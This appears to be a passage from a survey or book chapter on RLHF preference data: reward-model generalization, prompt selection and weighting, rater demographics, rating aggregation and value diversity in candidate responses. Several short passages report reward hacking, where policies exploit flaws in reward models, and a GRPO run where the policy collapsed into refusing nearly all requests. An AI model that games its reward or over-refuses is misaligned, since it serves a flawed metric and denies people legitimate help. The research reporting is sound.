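People can differ in stable ways and still agree a great deal about what makes a response good. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for such agreement in an early Arena dataset. They kept 18,319 votes on English conversations with a single prompt, excluding ties. For each vote, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and the voter's choice, and asked for the likely reasons. They then had the model merge the resulting 4,469 different labels into 230 broader categories, and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

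Those 21 categories cover over 89% of the original labels. A vote could have more than one reason, and clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and conciseness and relevance in 15% each. The researchers also asked 50 people to choose likely explanations for past votes from a list. These people chose GPT-4o's explanation over 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time.

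Vodrahalli and colleagues say the categories capture over 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the 89% is the share of an AI model's labels that fit into 21 categories. The analysis didn't follow individual voters or ask them for their reasons. Some categories are also very broad, such as "clarity", which includes visual imagery. The checkers were explaining other people's choices, and an explanation as general as clarity will often seem plausible.

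People who judge responses by the same list of reasons can still want different responses. Thoroughness and conciseness are both among the most common categories, but they often conflict, and the weight a person gives each one can change which model suits them best. For instance, GPT-4 ranked first overall, but on votes where conciseness was a reason, it ranked third and the older GPT-3.5 ranked first. A small set of categories could therefore make differences between users easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the differences are small.

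The categories also reflect Arena's largely technical mix of prompts. Humour was almost never a reason for preferring a response about computer science, but was much more common in the arts and humanities. A dataset with more moral and political questions might need other categories, or might give the existing ones very different weights.

PRISM offers more direct evidence of agreement because its participants stated their own priorities. Before talking to any model, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Participants disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, and those ratings averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. This suggests that a single reward function loses less when the choice depends on whether a response is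 correct or well written than when it depends on whose values the response expresses. But the stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular responses, so surveying people's priorities can't replace collecting their judgements of actual responses.

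## Experiments that change the prompts

PRISM's participants largely agreed that responses should be accurate, fluent and helpful. But even if everyone agreed about every response, the choice of prompts would affect the finished model. A reward model has to score responses to prompts unlike those in its training data, and what it learned about length or style may be wrong for them. The prompts used in policy training matter too, because a model tends to improve most on the kinds of requests it is trained on.

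### Prompt shift and response shift

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two ways the data a reward model scores can differ from its training data. In a prompt shift, the prompts are different, as when a developer trains the reward model on programming questions and then uses it to score answers about cooking. In a response shift, the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source. Every run of RLHF produces some response shift, because training changes the policy that generates the responses.

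LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested changes to prompts and changes to responses separately on an early reward model. They used human comparisons of summaries, in which the prompt is the text to summarise. They used software to translate the English prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how confident the reward model was and how often it was right.

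| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points but improved calibration, while translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost 7 points and made calibration worse. In another test, the researchers inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they had expected, even with completely random prompts.

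A reward model that can rank summaries without the original text is probably relying on qualities such as fluency, so it could fail to detect factual errors in a well-written summary. The translation test may understate the harm from unfamiliar prompts, because translating a prompt doesn't change the request. When users ask for recipes instead of code, the qualities that make a response good also change.

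LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the size of the rewards. Given one familiar example and one with translated summaries, their measure correctly identified the translated one about 73% of the time. When only the prompts were translated, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The overall level of the rewards may have been a weak indicator because training fixes only the differences between rewards for the same prompt.

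Lin and colleagues used larger models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and real differences between datasets. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on five others. Accuracy averaged about 77% on unseen comparisons from the training dataset and 66% on the other datasets. But the datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating instructions as well as their prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

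| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on Arena | Accuracy on Anthropic's 2022 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

UltraFeedback is a dataset in which GPT-4 judged responses to prompts from many sources. A reward model trained on it predicted Arena's votes as well as one trained on Arena itself. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, compared with 22,000 in the Arena dataset, so its size and variety apparently made up for the mismatch. Both models did badly on Anthropic's data, which includes comparisons for harmlessness. A reward model that has learned to favour helpful responses will get many of those wrong, even if it handles the prompts well. Low accuracy on another dataset alone therefore doesn't show that the prompts are the problem.

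Lin and colleagues ran two more controlled tests on the same small model. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same raters had judged. To test response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. They were mainly interested in DPO, whose implicit reward was less accurate than an explicit reward model in both tests. Across the mixed datasets, the two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data DPO's reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by up to 7.

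The difference also affected the policy. The researchers trained Gemma-2B further on new prompts, using one or the other reward to choose between its responses. Two more rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions, from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Tests of newer reward models

A follow-up on six newer models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, confirms only part of this. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback. The implicit ones were usually less accurate when GPT-4.1 had reworded the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. But on maths and programming, which were far from most of the training data, they were at least as accurate as the explicit ones.

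A simpler experiment shows why wording matters so much to DPO. The researchers wrote several responses that agreed with a statement and several that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. DPO's implicit reward depends on the probability of particular words. Raising the probability of "I agree" can lower that of another phrase with the same meaning, because the two are alternatives for the same place in the response. An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for phrases with similar meanings.

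For a developer whose users ask about new subjects, this weakens the case against DPO. The explicit reward models also lost accuracy when Razin and colleagues reworded or translated ordinary chat responses, which supports LeVine and colleagues' finding about responses. However, the maths and programming tests changed the prompts and the responses together. They also mostly have right and wrong answers, so they show little about whether a reward model can apply a preference about tone learned on one subject to another.

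*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adjust their scores to the prompt. Each test case has four responses in different styles, and an AI model writes a prompt to suit each one. In a case about armed robbery, a short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The responses stay the same, so which one should win depends only on the prompt. Four reward models based on language models of about 8 billion parameters averaged between 65% and 70%. Newer reward models therefore still often fail to account for the requested style, even when the prompt states it more plainly than most users would.

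Developers can also look directly for failures on realistic prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from real use and avoids those that developers already use to test finished models. Many of its rejected responses are incorrect or off-topic, so it mostly measures accuracy in cases where people should agree. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large pool of prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagree most, then ask a trusted judge to settle them. They found systematic failures this way, and the method needs few judgements. But because it picks the most disputed cases, it can't show how often a reward model fails on ordinary prompts.

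### Training on real, synthetic and Arena prompts

A less accurate reward model does not necessarily make the finished model much worse. To measure the effect on the finished model, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, removed disagreement between raters by using a single large reward model from Nvidia to judge both the training responses and the final results. They trained the same Llama 3 model twice with DPO, once on real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and once on synthetic prompts, then compared both versions with the model before training.

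| Training prompts | Win rate on unseen real prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic | 67.3% | 73.3% |

Training on matching prompts gave a win rate about 3 points higher than training on synthetic prompts when the test prompts came from the same source. Measured from the 50% that an unchanged model would score, synthetic prompts still produced 84% of the gain from matching prompts. On AlpacaEval, synthetic prompts did slightly better, although the uncertainty ranges for the two win rates overlap. Real prompts are therefore not always better, and they help most when they come from the people the model will serve or from people who ask for similar things.

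Sun and colleagues' other results suggest that a response shift can lower a model's win rate far more than this prompt shift did. With a different training method, their 8-billion-parameter model won 79% of comparisons when trained on the judge's own scores, but only 57% when trained on scores from a reward model fitted to the judge's choices, even though the training and test prompts came from the same source. In these runs, the fitted reward kept rising while the judge's scores fell. The policy had apparently moved towards responses that the fitted reward model overrated.

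Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report a much larger benefit from matching data. Some of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same number of examples, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each copy's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

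| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena's prompts more than doubled, and most of the gain came from raising the share of Arena data from zero to 30%. Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the model improved on Arena but not in general. The scores do show that a model can improve a lot on ArenaHard without gaining academic knowledge. But the MMLU score fell only slightly, and it fell less with 70% Arena data than with 30%. A multiple-choice test also shows little about whether the model became better or worse at writing letters or planning meals.

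The prompts may also not have produced the whole gain. This was fine-tuning on example responses, not preference training, so the Arena data changed the responses as well as the prompts. Sun and colleagues had the same starting model write the responses to both sets of prompts, so the difference they found, about 3 points, is a better estimate of what the prompts alone contribute.

Some Arena prompts also recur word for word. Of those Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again in January 2025. A developer with recent Arena data can therefore train on some of the prompts that will affect its next ranking. Over longer periods, the mix of prompts changes a lot. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so old data would poorly represent the site's current visitors.

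### The case against copying user traffic

A set of prompts that exactly matched user traffic would contain very few rare requests. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a reward model badly wrong about a prompt missing from its training data, even if raters almost always agree.

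The proof uses a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of each response. There are N prompts, each with the same two possible responses, A and B, and A is better by the same amount on every prompt. On all prompts but one, A and B differ only in feature 1. On the remaining prompt, A is better because of feature 2, while feature 1 favours B. The developer can collect far fewer than N comparisons and probably misses the unusual prompt. Feature 1 then explains every choice in the data, so the fitted model gives it all the weight and picks B on the unusual prompt, even though A is much better.

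With N prompts and T comparisons, the probability of this failure is at least 1 − 2T/N. For a million prompts and 10,000 comparisons, that is at least 98%. The reward lost on the unusual prompt is about 13.8, a gap at which raters would choose B about once in a million comparisons.

However, the theorem concerns a reward model's performance on its worst prompt. If users send all million prompts equally often, the average loss is only about 0.00001, and choosing prompts to match user traffic is a sensible way to keep average performance high. The result matters more when a rare mistake could be serious, for instance if the unusual prompt comes from someone describing a drug overdose.

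Das and colleagues propose a method that chooses the prompt and pair of responses the reward model is most uncertain about. Under their assumptions, the guaranteed limit on the worst loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. They tested a practical version on film reviews, with an automatic classifier in place of raters. A reward model trained on 5% of the available comparisons, chosen by the method, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random.

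In a test with Anthropic's 2022 data, a policy trained with active selection won 60% of comparisons against one trained with random selection. The researchers had filled more than half of the training pool with pairs of responses that their judge scored almost equally, which they expected to disadvantage random selection. The judge was again an automatic model with one consistent set of preferences, so the experiments don't show how well active selection would work with raters who disagree. With such raters, oversampling also affects whose preferences prevail.

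Prompts for policy training need no new human ratings, so developers can add them by the million. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million prompts to an existing million, but the policy did no better. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored the policy's response higher on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers checked by hand, many of these responses were worse than the reference and had scored higher because of flaws in the reward model.

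They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. On a broad set of tests, this raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Training first on programming and maths prompts, whose answers are easier to check, raised it to 35.4. Human evaluators also preferred the model with both changes, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 for the one trained on the original prompts. In a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

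This is good evidence that adding prompts can be useless, but it is less clear that the selected prompts helped because they were difficult. A low score can mean that the prompt is hard for the policy, or only that the policy has not learned to exploit the reward model's errors on it. With a more reliable reward model, the discarded prompts might have been useful. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier work on DPO in which overly difficult examples made training worse and removing them helped. Their tests measured skills such as reasoning and programming, so the results don't show whether the selected prompts made the model better at what most users ask for.

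### Weighting comparisons to match use

A developer can oversample difficult or rare prompts and still fit the reward model to the user population's mix, by giving each comparison a weight:

weight = share of this kind of prompt in use / share in the data

Suppose programming makes up 30% of the data but 4% of use, roughly the shares on Arena and ChatGPT. Each programming comparison gets a weight of 4/30, or about 0.13, and every other comparison gets 96/70, or about 1.37. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the 3,000 programming comparisons then count as 400, and the other 7,000 count as 9,600. These weights would reduce the share of choices for the shorter response from 52% to about 42%. The crude reward model that could learn only whether shorter responses are better would then correctly favour longer responses outside programming.

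Weighting makes the averages less precise, because some comparisons now count for very little. By a standard formula, the weighted dataset gives averages about as precise as those from 7,600 comparisons collected in the right proportions. The loss is greater when a kind of prompt is underrepresented in the data. If programming made up 4% of the data and 30% of use, each programming comparison would need a weight of 7.5, and the 10,000 comparisons would be equivalent to only about 3,600. It is therefore safer to collect too many examples of a rare kind of prompt and reduce their weight than to collect too few and increase it.

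The weights also correct only the differences the developer has measured. If the programming prompts come mostly from professionals but the users are mostly students, a single weight for all programming prompts won't correct that mismatch.

Weighting can't help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the dataset. Suppose 1% of users' messages are in Swahili and the dataset has none. The formula would divide by zero, and there would be no comparison to weight. The reward model would have to generalize from other languages. Even five Swahili comparisons among the 10,000 would be little better. Each would need a weight of 20, so one careless choice would count as much as 20 ordinary comparisons.

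## Experiments that change the raters or the responses they compare

Weights can also correct the mix of raters. If women make up 30% of raters but half of users, a developer can count each woman's choices 1.67 times and each man's 0.71 times. This changes the model only if women's ratings would train it differently from men's. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* by training separate models on different groups' ratings.

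### Separate models for different groups of raters

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants. Each person read five prompts about gender, each with one response, and rated the responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. A small model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes after being instructed to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

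All the raters judged responses from the same pool, so different topics can't explain the differences between groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, and the difference in probability is smaller. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a high toxicity rating, the ratio implies a 45% chance for a man. The table gives the same conversion for all the significant differences.

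| Raters | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Chance of a high rating if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
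| Black, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

These are seven of the 70 group differences the researchers estimated. All seven have p-values of about 0.01 or lower, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the models' responses. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'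 ratings. Training on women's ratings made models 3.4 points less toxic than training on men's.

The gaps were consistent across the seven models, but all the models were trained on ratings from the same people, so they are not independent tests. The study had 138 Black participants, so each side of that comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 responses. Unless the researchers matched the ratings, the two groups mostly rated different responses, which could explain part of the gap. Training on ratings from two randomly chosen groups would have shown how large a gap arises by chance.

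The scores also depend on how one AI judge rates emotional awareness. Black participants and conservatives had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants and liberals did, so the groups may understand the term differently. Ali and colleagues did not ask any group whether it preferred the model trained on its own ratings.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighting each group properly would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

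### Combining three ratings of the same response

How the researchers combined ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. They trained models on five versions of the toxicity data and measured how much toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings in the training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
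| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. That difference, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives.

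However, the versions had different amounts of data. The first had 5,475 ratings, while the next three had one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of responses, so only about 260 were left for the unanimous version. Its weak result may be due mainly to this small amount of data.

Dataset size doesn't explain why averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, since averaging also leaves one label per response. A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and five possible ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and because the researchers broke ties at random, the label could be 5. The average rounds to 3. When a response has only two ratings, any disagreement is a tie. In these cases, majority voting is the same as picking a rater at random, and the two methods did have similar results.

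Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, because ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The experiment is good evidence for using all the ratings a developer has paid for, but it doesn't show that the trained models reflect minority views. To show that, the researchers would have had to test the models on cases where the minority and majority wanted different things.

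Coarser rating scales also lost information. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, by 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three categories, and by 0.198 when they used two. The two-category version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

Another result suggests that the models learned something quite general. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than the 0.083 from training on ratings of emotional awareness. The original responses included some very offensive ones, and learning to avoid those would improve both scores.

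### One rater's choice and the population's split

Most preference datasets have only one rater per comparison, so ratings can't be averaged. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that a reward model should predict what share of people prefer each response. A single rater's choice can represent that share only as 0% or 100%. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a randomly chosen rater's choice is off by 30 percentage points when the rater picks A and by 70 when the rater picks B, or 42 on average. The average error is 9.5 points if 95% prefer A. If people split evenly, the error is 50 points whichever response the rater picks.

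These errors cancel out if the reward model is trained on enough similar comparisons, which is why Anthropic's 2022 reward models could accurately predict the probabilities of choices from single answers. They matter more when the dataset has few similar prompts.

Padmakumar and colleagues had three annotators classify 150 comparisons from six datasets. The annotators judged whether each prompt had a single correct answer, like a factual question, or several, like a request for advice. They also judged whether the two responses were clearly different or near-paraphrases of each other, and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each one. They classified 106 of the 150 prompts as having several correct answers.

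The researchers then compared these estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. For prompts with several correct answers from datasets the reward model had not trained on, it was only 0.25. The correlation was almost the same for paraphrases (0.63) as for clearly different responses (0.64).

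To improve the predictions, the researchers asked Llama 3 70B ten times which of two responses was better and turned the split into a margin:

margin = |number of judgements for A − 5| / 5

The margin is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.6 if they split 8 to 2, and 0 if they split evenly. During training, the reward model has to score the preferred response further above the other when the margin is large. It can thus learn larger score gaps where people probably agree than where they probably don't.

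This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers from 0.57 to 0.63, and from 0.25 to 0.38 on unfamiliar datasets. It had almost no effect on prompts with one correct answer. The average error for prompts with several correct answers fell from 26 points to 23.

The improvement is modest and uncertain. Only 34 comparisons were both unfamiliar and open to several correct answers, so the measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The target was also three annotators' estimate rather than a count of real users' choices. Ten answers from one AI model measure how unsure that model is, which may have little to do with how people differ. The margin also ignores which response the AI model favoured. If all ten judgements contradict the human rater, the margin is still 1, and training pushes the reward model harder towards the rater's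 choice. Collecting several human judgements would be better, and Padmakumar and colleagues present their method as a cheap substitute for doing so.

### A survey using responses written to express different values

Even with many raters per comparison, a dataset records preferences only among the responses it contains. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers, mostly at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States.

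The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for a funny wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four responses to each. One was the default response from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. For the other three, the researchers had the same model write responses from different value perspectives, then picked by hand two that expressed opposite values and one balanced between them.

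For 70% of the prompts, the values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular and rational ones. The other contrasts survival values, which stress economic and physical security, with self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and support for diversity. On the first dimension, choosing a traditional response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1. The second used the same scale, from 0 for survival to 1 for self-expression. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of the scores for their choices.

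The distributions of scores in the five countries were very similar, clustering around the balanced position but spreading widely in all directions. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries in answers about God or abortion, but not in how people wanted a chatbot to help with a wedding toast. Ali and colleagues' data, which showed no difference between Germans and Americans, fit this pattern. Making a separate model for each country would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

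The researchers next gave the same prompts to 21 AI models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from early 2025 or before. GPT-4o judged whether each response was more traditional or more secular than the balanced response, and made the same kind of comparison on the other dimension. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the models' range.

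Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to write an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

The 41% is the share of participants who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions, so it doesn't measure how many people the models satisfied. The main analysis excludes all cases where participants chose the default response. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default was usually secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. Including them shifted scores towards self-expression, but a substantial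 share of people in every country remained on the survival side.

Leaving out the default also makes each person's score less reliable. An American who saw 20 prompts would have had about 14 on the two dimensions and chosen something other than the default on five or six of them, about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would score below 0.25 or above 0.75 on a dimension about 30% of the time. Much of the spread in scores could therefore be due to chance, and only repeated questions would show how much. The survey does show that people often choose kinds of responses that the models rarely write, so the choice of candidate responses is a problem.

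### Preferences for responses that raters never see

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a response that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If a model writes two secular responses, a religious rater can only choose the better secular response. In the simplest case, the reward is

reward = a × clarity + b × religious content

Neither response has any religious content, so the gap between their rewards is a × (difference in clarity), which does not depend on b. Every value of b therefore fits the data equally well, even with a thousand more raters or a perfectly representative panel.

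Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Developers usually generate each candidate response independently. When the researchers did this for their everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented response, averaged across models. If each response had the same chance of being traditional, about 4% of responses would be traditional, and only about 8% of comparisons in a dataset with two responses per prompt would pair a traditional response with another kind.

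Sampling a model's words more randomly did not reliably help. The four responses usually expressed the same values, even when their wording differed.

Existing datasets seem to have the same problem. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference datasets express nearly identical values. They tracked how models answered 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, using GPT-4o to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed the answers quickly, raising the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points in one Llama model. Training on preferences afterwards usually changed the answers much less.

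Bhatia and colleagues call the later changes minimal, but some of the changes they report are larger than that. Supportive answers about climate action rose by 20 points with one reinforcement learning method and by 27 with a relative of DPO, but by only 1 with DPO itself. The researchers also built a dataset whose responses clearly differed in values. Preference training on it could change the model's values, and the outcome again depended on the training method.

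### Asking one model for four different responses

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They do this by instructing one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The instruction doesn't name any values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%.

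One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four of GPT-4o's independent responses agreed to chat and asked about the user's thoughts or the task. Of the deliberately varied responses, one offered to talk through the task, another suggested working on it for five minutes, and a third defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

To test whether the variety helps training, the researchers used PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the first set independently and the second using the new instruction. The third set was PRISM's original responses from 21 models. An AI judge based on GPT-4o then simulated a rater who cares about only one value, such as tradition, by always choosing the response that expressed it most. The researchers trained two Llama models with four methods and had the same judge compare them with the untrained versions. The table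 shows the larger model's results for traditional values, with 50% meaning no change.

| Method | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's responses from 21 models | Varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

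Across four values, four methods and two models, the varied responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival values in its prompt. Gains were smallest for secular values because the models' responses already reflected them. Win rates with varied responses for those values ranged from 54% to 70%.

Using 21 models added surprisingly little variety, although PRISM's responses may have been at a disadvantage because the models were told to be brief. The comparison between the two sets from Llama avoids that problem, but it is less controlled for GRPO than for DPO. In several GRPO runs with independent responses, the researchers had to increase the penalty for distance from the starting model, which also limits how much the model can learn. Otherwise, the policy collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything.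 For the larger model and traditional values, the penalty was the same for both sets, and the win rate still rose from 61.6% to 79.4%.

Only the AI judge evaluated the trained models. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 86% of the time about traditional and secular values and 78% about survival and self-expression. Using the same judge for training and testing is reasonable here, since the question was whether a model could learn any consistent preference from the data. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model usually can't learn these values from independently generated responses. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested it on only two dimensions. An instruction to vary values may still produce four long responses, which would not help a rater who wants a short one.

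The simulated rater was also perfectly consistent, so the experiments couldn't test what happens when raters disagree. In that case, showing raters varied responses, many of which the model rarely writes by itself, can raise the worst-case loss of average utility under RLHF, though not under Nash learning. A single reward fitted to the new comparisons would also still combine everyone's choices into one ranking, even if the data now showed that people disagreed about faith.

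### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among four responses from Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn of a conversation, three responses were deliberately varied and one was the default. In later turns, participants wrote the prompts themselves and all four responses were varied.

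| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters split on the same prompt. Each person answered only once per prompt, so researchers can't tell whether a rater would answer the same way again. The dataset links each person's choices, which makes it useful for training personalised reward models. It also includes written explanations for 44% of comparisons.

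The researchers told participants to follow their own opinions and not to guess what the company might value. To catch careless work, they included questions with only one relevant response, such as a school essay shown alongside a recipe, a joke and a cruise booking. A person with unusual values would pass this test but might have failed OpenAI's test of agreement with its researchers. Auditors also read samples of the written explanations. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks.

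Recruiting a representative group was difficult even with Meta's resources and pay of $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of participants were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors needed to read the explanations. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics. In that subset, 77% of Americans had completed post-secondary education.

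The prompts shared by many raters also leave out some of the most divisive subjects. Llama, which generated them, was instructed to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other topics. Participants could raise politics and religion in their own prompts, but each of those prompts normally has only one rater.

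## Reward models and assistants in use

Researchers rarely see the raters, prompts and instructions behind a finished system, but they can ask it questions from public opinion polls and compare its answers with the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Language models are awkward to survey because they may refuse a question or answer it differently when it is reworded. Refusals are not a problem with reward models, which score any answer they receive.

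### Comparing reward scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models from 2023 on 493 of Pew's questions. Each reward model scored every available answer to a question, and Elle turned the scores into percentages:

share of answer A = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

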